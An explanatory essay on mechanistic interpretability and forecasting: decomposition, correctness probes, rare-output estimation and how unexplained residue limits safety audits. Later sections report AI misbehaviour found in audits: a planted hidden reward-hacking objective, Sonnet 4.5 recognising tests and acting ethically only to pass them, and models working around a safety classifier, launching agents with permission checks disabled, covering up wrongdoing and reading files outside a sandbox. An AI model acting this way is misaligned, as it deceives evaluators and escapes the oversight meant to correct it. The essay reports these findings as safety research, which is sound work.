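Parameter decomposition starts from the original weights instead of imitating their effects. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original matrices. The pieces are trained so that the model needs few of them for any given token. About 10,000 were used overall, but an average of only 205 mattered for each token.

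In theory, this is the most promising of these methods for saving computation. The model's layers have about 28 million weights. A piece has at most 3,840 numbers, so 205 pieces have fewer than 800,000, which leaves at least 35 times fewer numbers to multiply. With only the important pieces, the model predicted text as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. By the usual scaling rules, an ordinary model trained with 12 percent of the compute would have about a third as many weights. If someone already knew which 205 pieces to use, the pieces would therefore need much less computation than an equally good small model.

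Nobody knows in advance which pieces of the model are important for a given token, so a separate neural network selects them, and its computation has to be added to the total. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method with transcoders by counting active pieces and weights, not by measuring running time. Their method did better than transcoders when each used its standard training, but it had no clear advantage when both were trained for the same objective.

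Removing the pieces of the decomposition that seem unimportant can still disrupt the model. Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimizer choose how much of each of these pieces to remove to cause as much disruption as possible. After 20 search steps, the output had changed moderately, and the text was still partly sensible. After 160 steps, the measured difference was about 30 times larger. Random removals did much less damage, so the decomposition describes typical behavior better than worst-case behavior. The researchers argue that a good decomposition wouldn't have to survive every such attack, but they consider this one not at all robust to the longer searches.

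### Equal accuracy with less computation

None of these methods has produced a readable replacement that matches a language model on general text and takes less computation to run. The Qwen transcoder and the pruned neurons save a little computation but change the model's behavior. The weight-sparse models have no reconstruction error, but they need far more computation than dense models with the same ability.

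On its narrow task, however, the quotation-mark circuit needs only a tiny fraction of the full sparse model's computation. Pruned circuits in dense models are larger but can also reach a chosen accuracy with only part of the network. Using such a circuit on ordinary text, though, would require a way to recognize where it applies, and that check would have to take less computation than a forward pass.

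## Forecasting language model behavior from its internals

A replacement model can at best save part of each forward pass. A long answer offers a much larger saving, because the model has to run once for every token it writes. Several groups have therefore tried to predict something about the whole answer from the activations that the model computes while processing the question. They mostly use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. The usual kind is linear:

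score = (weight₁ × activation₁) + (weight₂ × activation₂) + … + constant

This takes a few thousand multiplications, which is negligible next to a forward pass.

### Will the answer be right?

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to get right and those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the weights of a probe. As few as 160 questions gave a fairly robust probe, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

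Researchers usually evaluate such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The main alternative to the probe in this experiment was a predictor that used none of the model's activations, only a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate OpenAI model. It did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but the probe did better when the researchers applied both to other kinds of factual questions without retraining them. The probe's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.18 higher than that of the best alternative on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.10 to 0.22 higher on questions about famous people's birth years. None of the methods worked well on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

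Trivia answers are short, so these forecasts save little computation. They can take slightly less than a single pass over the question, because the best layer for the probe was usually between the middle and the end of the model, and the layers after it don't have to run.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested probes on math and programming problems that need much longer answers. One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. The probes predicted whether the most common of the model's five answers would be right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their AUROC was about 0.85 at all three settings.

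The probe's average AUROC over three math datasets fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict from the question. Most of the drop comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranked the two failures. A set of 2,975 problems from another competition, the AMC, is a better test, and the AUROC there fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the average drop.

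Probes often do worse on a new dataset, even within mathematics. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.66 on MATH, while one trained on MATH scored 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.52 on GSM8K, barely better than guessing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) finds a similar pattern in activations recorded while models write out their reasoning. Probes transferred better among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks than between any of these and arithmetic.

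### The saving on one set of problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated costs from a commercial provider's price list, which makes it possible to work out the saving. At high effort, five answers to each of the 5,000 MATH test problems would cost $40, at 30 cents per million tokens. That is about 133 million tokens, or 5,300 per answer. If a typical problem is 100 tokens long, then:

running the model: 100 + 5 × 5,300 = 26,600 tokens

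using the probe: 100 tokens

Generating the five answers takes about 270 times as much computation as running the probe, and generating one takes about 54 times as much. This is the largest saving on a realistic task in any of the language model experiments so far, and using the probe requires no understanding of how the model solves the problems.

The forecast gives only the probability that the model will answer correctly, so it is much less informative than the run it replaces. But a run doesn't show whether the model's answer is right unless someone has the answer key, so for a new problem the probe can supply information that a single run doesn't.

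Training the probe also required generating five answers to each of 7,500 problems. The probe therefore has to make about 7,500 forecasts before it saves any computation overall, which is more than the test set contains. A probe that needed only a few hundred examples, like the ones for trivia, would start saving computation much sooner.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five models or settings, based on the predicted chance of success and the price. On MATH, this matched the 92 percent accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort for about 70 percent less money. Using the medium setting for every problem would have saved slightly more and reached 91.4 percent, so the probes' advantage over this simpler policy is small. A router with perfect forecasts of which models would succeed would have reached 95.7 percent for about half the price of the medium setting,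 so better forecasts would be valuable.

### How much the activations add

Some of a probe's success comes from information already in the question. On MATH at high effort, a predictor that used only the frequencies of words in the problem had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the probe. The activations therefore add some information, but word frequencies alone give most of the probe's improvement over chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

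He and Jiralerspong (2026) test this more directly in *Context-Answer Metamodels*. They trained networks to predict a model's average activations while it writes an answer, using only its activations from the prompt. They used 500,000 training prompts with four sampled answers each. The forecasts became more accurate as the number of prompts grew, and they also worked on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data.

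The researchers then replaced the prompt activations with those of an older model, Qwen2.5, and trained the networks to predict the answer activations of two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. This worked almost as well as using each newer model's own prompt activations, even though Gemma 4 comes from a different company and splits text into tokens differently. The forecasts therefore probably rely mostly on information about the prompt that any competent model would extract, rather than on details of the target model's own mechanism. This is useful for someone who only wants forecasts, because a small model could process the prompts for a large one.

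He and Jiralerspong also applied probes for behaviors such as deception and self-harm to the predicted activations. This worked better than predicting the behavior directly from the prompt in all four groups of behaviors they tested, though some gains were small. Their forecasts of how much answers would vary were less reliable. The predicted variance was 1.3 to 2 times the observed variance.

Another alternative to probing a model's internals is to measure its confidence from its output probabilities. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that confidence and internal signals were about equally good at identifying correct answers to ordinary factual questions. Internal signals were much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where models are often confidently wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the apparent advantage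 of probes comes from badly calibrated output probabilities. Once these were corrected, internal activations added only 0.008 to 0.076 to the AUROC.

Recalibrating confidence is a reasonable alternative for one-word answers. For long answers it no longer saves computation, because the model has to write the answer before anyone can measure its confidence in it. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) has the same limitation because it uses activations from sampled answers. It was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but it too became less reliable on some unfamiliar datasets.

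### Forecasts from known mechanisms

A probe finds a pattern that correlates with success in the probe's training data. This gives no reason to expect the same correlation in new conditions, and the pattern may not affect the output. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that could detect when a model was calculating from corrupted input, but stresses that detecting this is different from predicting what the model will do. An account of the circuit could support better predictions by identifying the internal quantity that determines the answer. Researchers could then check whether the model still computes that quantity correctly when the prompts change.

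*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One of its five tasks uses sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found that models solve this partly by computing whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located the part of the activations that encodes this position by swapping activations between prompts until they found a part whose replacement changed the answer as the proposed mechanism implies.

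Their best forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, uses these swaps on new prompts. Suppose the new prompt is in another language and its answer is the second name. The researchers copy the position signal from this prompt into the "Mary and John" prompt, where the model should now answer "John" instead of "Mary". They repeat this with K familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly:

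score = number of prompts with the expected answer ÷ K

A high score means the new prompt produced a clear position signal that works in many contexts, so the model has probably answered correctly. A low score suggests that the usual mechanism has failed.

On familiar prompts, the methods that used the mechanism were about as good as ordinary probes and confidence scores. The differences were larger when Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. These are five of their ten tests, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each:

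| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

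The two probe columns show most clearly whether knowing a mechanism improves a learned predictor. Both probes are the same kind of classifier trained on the same labels, but one reads the last token of the prompt, a common default, and the other reads the place where the researchers had found the causal variable. Over all ten tests, the average AUROC was 0.71 for the last-token probe and 0.78 for the other. Almost all of the gain came from the tasks about prices, names and facts. The two probes scored nearly the same on the other two tasks, where researchers knew only part of the mechanism.

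Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, but it doesn't save computation. If an answer takes N forward passes, the method takes about N × K, because the model has to answer each of the K altered prompts. With ten altered prompts, it takes about ten times as much computation as running the model on the original prompt, though it removes the need for an answer key. Probing the causal variable can take as little as half a forward pass when that variable is in the model's middle layers as it processes the prompt, so mechanistic knowledge can make a forecast more reliable without extra computation per forecast.

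These comparisons leave out the work of finding the mechanisms, most of which Huang and colleagues took from earlier research. Also, some early-layer signals had large causal effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

### Rare outputs

Methods that use internals are more promising for estimating the probability of a rare output, because estimating it by running the model may take billions of runs instead of one. ARC can estimate such probabilities from the weights of wide random networks, but nobody has a comparable method for trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two other approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers.

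Their inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens, such as fragments of Python code or English words. For each kind of input, they picked 256 output tokens that the model ranks first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They ran the model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that few runs, plain sampling would usually never find an input on which a given token ranks first.

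The first approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary runs and uses it to estimate what would happen in rare cases. The best version splits each final activation into a part along a direction that favors the target token and a part containing everything else. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and sorting lets the method count the successes without checking every combination. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

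The other approach is importance sampling. It runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that choice:

estimate = average of (normal probability of the input ÷ probability of choosing it), counting only inputs that give the rare output

For example, suppose the output occurs exactly when the input ends with a certain word, which normally happens in one of every million inputs. If the tester makes a tenth of the inputs end with that word, each success counts as 0.00001. A thousand runs would give about 100 successes and an estimate of 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, which is one in a million.

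Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and that importance sampling did best. Hilton later said that black-box methods were ahead for now, but noted that "black-box" is a loose label here because their importance sampling uses gradients from inside the model. Activation extrapolation uses only the last layer, and neither method uses a circuit, so the experiment compared statistical shortcuts and didn't test mechanistic understanding.

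Importance sampling also benefited from information that an auditor wouldn't have. It often failed to find any input that produced the rare output, so it estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle zeros, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in the activation method. On the four-layer model, the activation method's average loss was then 47, compared with 380 and 707 for the two kinds of importance sampling.

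Parulekar and Liu added their own method, which had a loss of 28. It starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40 percent that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of these, and repeats. Reaching the rarest outputs takes around 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about one in a billion. When the score penalizes underestimates heavily, the older activation method does better because it tends to overestimate.

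The new method takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per output token, roughly a hundred times as much as 65,536 runs of the model but far less than the billions of runs needed to measure a one-in-a-billion event. However, plain sampling measures every output token at once. Using the new method on all 256 target tokens would take about half as much computation as the 4.3 billion runs that established the true probabilities, so its advantage is large only when the few outputs of concern are known in advance.

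All these results come from tiny models, random strings and single output tokens. Wu and Hilton describe a case where importance sampling should fail at any scale. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. This requires identifying the hash function inside the model, and none of the tested methods uses that kind of understanding.

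### Extrapolating from sampled runs

Anthropic's researchers have forecast rare behavior in much larger models without using internals at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of many prompts was to produce a harmful answer. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability p of success. The riskiest prompt among 100,000 is usually riskier than the riskiest among 1,000, and the researchers found that the increase tends to follow a pattern:

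log(−log p) falls along a straight line as log n increases

Here n is the number of prompts, and p is the probability that the riskiest one causes the problem behavior. Suppose p is 0.0001 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 0.0022 for the riskiest of 1,000, so that −log p falls by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, p will be about 0.017 for 10,000 prompts and 0.065 for 100,000. A developer could therefore predict a problem before any test prompt reliably caused it.

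Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test set.

This method is much closer to practical use than the rare-token experiments, since it covers real models and behaviors such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. But it assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it on prompts from a different distribution. ARC's mechanistic estimators are meant to avoid this assumption. In Hilton's example of the model that waits for 2032, tests without evidence of that date would provide nothing to extrapolate from.

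Researchers can also combine internals with sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common. They then sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results to estimate the original model's risk. The method took far fewer samples than ordinary testing. It requires a direction in the activations that promotes the behavior, but not an explanation of how the model produces it.

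### Predictors that need no understanding

Small imitation models are already in wide use as forecasters of large ones. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one parallel pass. The software keeps the guesses up to the first rejection, using a rule that leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. If each guess has an 80 percent chance of acceptance and the draft is four tokens long, the average number of tokens per check is:

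1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks tokens drafted by a smaller one, saves time because the chip fetches the large model's weights once for several tokens. It doesn't save FLOPs, since the large model still processes every token, including the rejected ones. Without the checks, the draft would be a low-compute forecast of the large model's text, but it would be reliable only for a short stretch. If each token has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is about 1 percent. Some draft models, such as EAGLE, learn from examples to predict the large model's upcoming internal features, without anyone identifying a circuit.

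A distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, is a serious alternative to a probe because it can write the whole answer. Using a probe on a 100-token question requires the large model to process those 100 tokens. A distilled model with 1 percent of the weights could write a 5,300-token answer with the computation the large model needs for about 53 tokens. That answer would also show what the large model might say, while the probe gives only a chance of success. But like a replacement model, a distilled model may make different mistakes from the original.

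A predictor can also work without running any version of the model. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a 2026 contest on this problem run by Stanford's AI Measurement Science (AIMS) group. Entrants submitted code that took the text of a question and a description of an AI system, including its developer, release date and reasoning setting, and estimated the probability that the system had answered correctly. Entrants could train on a public collection of past results, but could not run the system on the question.

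The contest uses the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, always forecasting 90 percent gives 0.09, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a predictor can tell hard questions from easy ones. The rules limit the information entries can use more than the computation. Entries may call commercial language models, and some could use more computation than it takes to produce the answers they predict.

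Submissions closed on November 30, 2026, and Stanford AIMS scheduled its analysis to start the next day. The winning scores should be a useful baseline for work on internals. If a probe can't beat the best entry on the same systems and questions, access to the activations isn't improving the forecast.

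## What the unexplained remainder means for auditing

Entrants in the Stanford contest can learn from past results because the new questions resemble the old ones. Auditors, who investigate whether a model has dangerous tendencies, also have to judge what it will do in untested situations. Some of the acts they worry about are so rare that a forecaster could ignore them and still get an excellent score. Whatever an explanation leaves unexplained therefore matters much more in an audit than in most forecasting.

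### Ruling out a one-in-a-million act

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behavior on 99 percent of inputs, and nobody knows anything about the other 1 percent. Out of a million random inputs, the explanation fails on about 10,000. If the model does something harmful on one input in a million, that input could easily be among the 10,000, so an auditor can't use the explanation to rule out the harmful behavior. Even 99.99 percent coverage leaves about 100 inputs unexplained. An auditor relying on coverage alone can rule out behavior that rare only if coverage exceeds 99.9999 percent.

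Random testing does better and doesn't require an explanation of the network. A tester who sees no harmful act in 3 million independent runs can say with 95 percent confidence that its probability is below one in a million. If the answers were as long as those in the MATH experiment and the price per token were the same, these runs would use about 16 billion tokens and cost about $4,800. Checking 3 million answers for harm might cost more than generating them.

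But the result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If no input is more than r times as common in real use as in testing, then:

probability of harm in use ≤ r × probability of harm in testing

If r is 1,000, the 3 million clean runs show only that the probability in use is below one in a thousand. If people will use the model on inputs that could never have appeared in the tests, r has no limit, and the tests guarantee nothing about those inputs.

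An explanation that covers 99 percent of inputs can make testing much more efficient if the auditor can prove that the harmful act never happens on those inputs and can quickly recognize the rest. The auditor can then run all the tests on the remaining 1 percent. An act that happens on one input in a million overall would happen on one in 10,000 of these, so 30,000 clean runs are enough. Finding those 30,000 inputs still means sorting through about 3 million random ones, so this helps only if sorting takes much less work than running the model. Researchers usually grade explanations of language models by their average accuracy, which provides neither the proof nor the sorting method.

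### Small residues and bounded residues

The average size of the residue is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Suppose a network takes a harmful action whenever an internal score exceeds 10. The explained part of the score is always between 0 and 3, and the rest is residue. In one such network, the residue averages 2 and never exceeds 5, so the score never exceeds 8 and the harmful action never happens. In another, the residue is zero except on one input in a million, where it is 20 and triggers the action. The second network's mean squared residue is 0.0004, at most a ten-thousandth of the first's. It is therefore much better explained by the usual measure of reconstruction error, even though it is the one that can take the harmful action.

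The average isn't completely useless, because a standard inequality limits how often the residue can be large:

share of inputs with a residue above t ≤ mean squared residue ÷ t²

In this example the residue can cause harm only when it exceeds 7, so a mean square of 0.0004 limits the harm to at most about 8 in a million inputs. However, the auditor has to know the mean square, and measuring it is as hard as testing for the harm directly. A sample of 100,000 random inputs has a 90 percent chance of missing the rare large value, in which case the measured residue is exactly zero.

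An audit meant to rule out a harmful act needs a limit on what the unexplained remainder can do. Researchers have proved such limits for tiny networks, but the limits can be very loose, as they were for the noise in the Max-of-K networks. The imitations of whole language models have no useful limit. Typical effects can also mislead about the worst case, as Bushnaq and colleagues found when they compared random removals with ones chosen to do damage.

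### What interpretability has contributed to audits

In a practice audit published in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was trained. Three uncovered its hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and didn't find the objective. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the exercise as a test of whether researchers can understand what is happening inside a model.

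In this exercise, the model's internals helped the teams locate a cause but didn't predict particular outputs. Because the successful teams also had the training data, it is hard to tell how much the internals added. But finding the objective makes forecasts possible. Marks and colleagues confirmed that the model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training, which an auditor who knew the objective could have predicted with almost no computation. The exercise doesn't show what it would mean if an audit found nothing, since the researchers had planted the objective.

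The clearest case from a real audit involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

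More runs of the original tests wouldn't have revealed this, because the problem was with the inputs. The method didn't save computation, since the researchers had to run the altered model to get the new figure, but knowledge of the internals made the runs more informative. The researchers didn't need to understand much about the model. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8 percent comes from scenarios designed to tempt the model, and subtracting the direction may have had side effects, so it doesn't predict how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed similar signals in Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deceptive behavior rose more than it had in any earlier model. The company called this moderately concerning and released the model.

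Checks like these are now a regular part of system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a much longer section on the model's internals. Anthropic monitored activations across a large number of training transcripts, analyzed overly aggressive actions, and examined two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. It also measured how often the model recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so.

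Most of this work explains or locates behavior in existing transcripts. Some of it shows what causes the behavior, which could eventually support forecasts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, reports that pushing the model's activations toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while pushing them toward negative emotions made them rarer. Few people would have guessed this, and the researchers had to run the altered model to find out.

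Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the analysis of internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so that analysis serves as a check on the behavioral tests. Anthropic and an outside tester found problems by watching the model work, not by predicting them from the model's internals. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, Anthropic saw the model do things like work around a safety classifier or start helper agents with permission checks disabled. The outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment.

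*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. One reason is that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The same concern could apply to checks on a model's internals. One tool for describing Mythos Preview's activations in words was an earlier version of the same model, and its descriptions could be made up. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but also warned that the same methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

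### Whether people can understand enough of a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that interpretability might provide something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models probably can't be compressed into terms a person could grasp. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph that someone can keep in mind is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, a far smaller model should have been enough. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

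No short account of a large model is probably exact, as Rao's theorem suggests. But nobody has to keep the whole explanation in mind at once. A programmer can fix a fault in a million lines of code by reading a few hundred of them. Unusual cases are a harder problem, because the programmer has to trust that the lines they haven't read don't interfere.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns spread across many neurons, such as a direction that tracks honesty, and adjusting those. The correction to Sonnet 4.5's tests worked in much the same way. But a single direction is an even shorter summary than a circuit, so it should miss unusual cases too. Their comparison with meteorologists, who forecast the weather without following every molecule, is also less reassuring for an audit, because a model, unlike the weather, may have been trained to look safe while it is being tested.

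Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he no longer saw a path to understanding AI systems deeply and reliably. He had once thought interpretability could reliably detect deception, reasoning that a model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processing. He now thinks researchers might find a deceptive mechanism, but that failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Models seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits besides their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses deception would be in the cleaner part, but he isn't sure.

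He doesn't expect behavioral tests to be highly reliable either, so he recommends combining many imperfect methods. How much this helps depends on how often the methods fail in the same cases. If one check misses 20 percent of dangerous models and another misses 30 percent, together they miss 6 percent when their failures are independent. If the second check misses every model that the first one misses, together they still miss 20 percent. A check on internals can therefore be worth adding even when it is less accurate than a behavioral test.

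One reader suggested removing the unexplained remainder instead of trying to limit it. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. This would avoid the problem in principle, but existing replacement models lose far more than 0.1 percent of the original's ability, and a readable feature may carry information not covered by its label. Nanda also worried that many parts that make sense individually could do something unexpected in combination. An auditor would still have to examine the replacement's behavior, even though the replacement would have no unexplained part.

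The disagreement about full understanding sharpened in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. It changed direction partly because it had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

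Gao, from the OpenAI team that trained the weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which is the kind of forecast an auditor needs. He concedes that all existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests of an explanation devised so far. A more realistic next goal would be a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

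A commenter on Gao's essay objected that full understanding is unattainable even one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. Experiments are also hard to interpret because of self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers disable one. The commenter thought that if Gao settled for strong but uncertain arguments, the ambitious approach would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

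Both approaches seem worthwhile for auditing because they suit different purposes. Simple tools can be enough to find a problem, as they were with Sonnet 4.5. Ruling one out would require something much closer to Gao's goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* points out that the pragmatic approach also doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a measurable task has stopped tracking what they care about. Sonnet 4.5's original tests had this problem. The sudden fall to exactly zero made people suspicious, but a fall to 2 percent might not have.

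### ARC's plan to estimate the probability of catastrophe

ARC is trying to avoid needing either human understanding or a strict limit on the residue. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector, built from other AI systems, that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average label is the probability of catastrophe. Developers would search for kinds of inputs that raise this average while training the model to lower it. However, a sufficiently capable model might fool the detector, and sampling is far too slow when catastrophes are rare. Mechanistic estimates are meant to solve the second problem.

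In June 2026, Winer described the Alignment Research Center's full plan. Software would monitor a model's training, record structure as it formed in the weights, and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Monitoring training matters because the finished weights could be obfuscated and, in the worst case, impossible to analyze.

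Much of this doesn't exist yet:

| Part of the plan | State in mid-2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Work for random multilayer perceptrons and some other random problems |
| Finding structure and turning it into advice | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| Handling real-world inputs | Now a set of specific technical questions, mostly not yet attempted |
| Defining good behavior | The most neglected part |
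| Detecting good-looking outputs produced for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

The plan treats the unexplained parts of a model as unrelated to one another unless the explanation gives a reason not to. Winer describes this as breaking a model into simple pieces that can't conspire. Studying one neuron at a time wouldn't be enough, because deception would depend on how the neurons interact. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the case for treating the unexplained parts as independent. That case matters more when the model is trained to lower the estimate, because training might create structure that the estimator misses instead of removing the danger.

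Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to illustrate the work that remains. Anyone can measure what fraction of random math problems it solves by testing it, but nobody can calculate that rate from how the model works.

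Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worth making because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI reaches that level. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. These are personal estimates by someone who has chosen to work on the plan, though they don't oversell it. The unexplained network with 432 weights is some evidence that the second bet is difficult.

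### If part of the residue is irreducible

Some of a model's computation may be impossible to predict without running it. An audit could still succeed, because the probability of a harmful act is an average, and averages can be easy to calculate even when individual outputs aren't. Suppose a model can cause harm only if its unexplained computation produces one particular 12-digit number. If the computation behaves like a random number generator, the auditor can calculate that the probability is one in a trillion without predicting any of the outputs. But it is difficult to show that the computation has no connection to the harmful number, since training could have created one.

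Auditors might also limit themselves to coarse properties, such as whether a model is good at hacking or usually recognizes tests. Forecasts of these properties can be accurate even if an irreducible residue remains, and they can help auditors decide what to test. But some claims that sound coarse are very detailed. "The model never reveals a password" describes one feature of the output, but it covers every possible input, so a single exception makes it false. "The model rarely reveals a password" is much easier to support if the auditor also states which inputs it covers.

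A useful intermediate result would be a proof that the irreducible part can't affect certain decisions. For example, a model's exact wording might be unpredictable while its decision to send money depended on a circuit that the auditor understood. The auditor could rule out an unauthorized payment without predicting the wording, but would need a limit on how much the rest of the network could influence the circuit. The same kind of limit protected the first network in the example with scores. Such a limit might be easier to establish for one decision than for everything a model does, though nobody has yet established one for a large language model.
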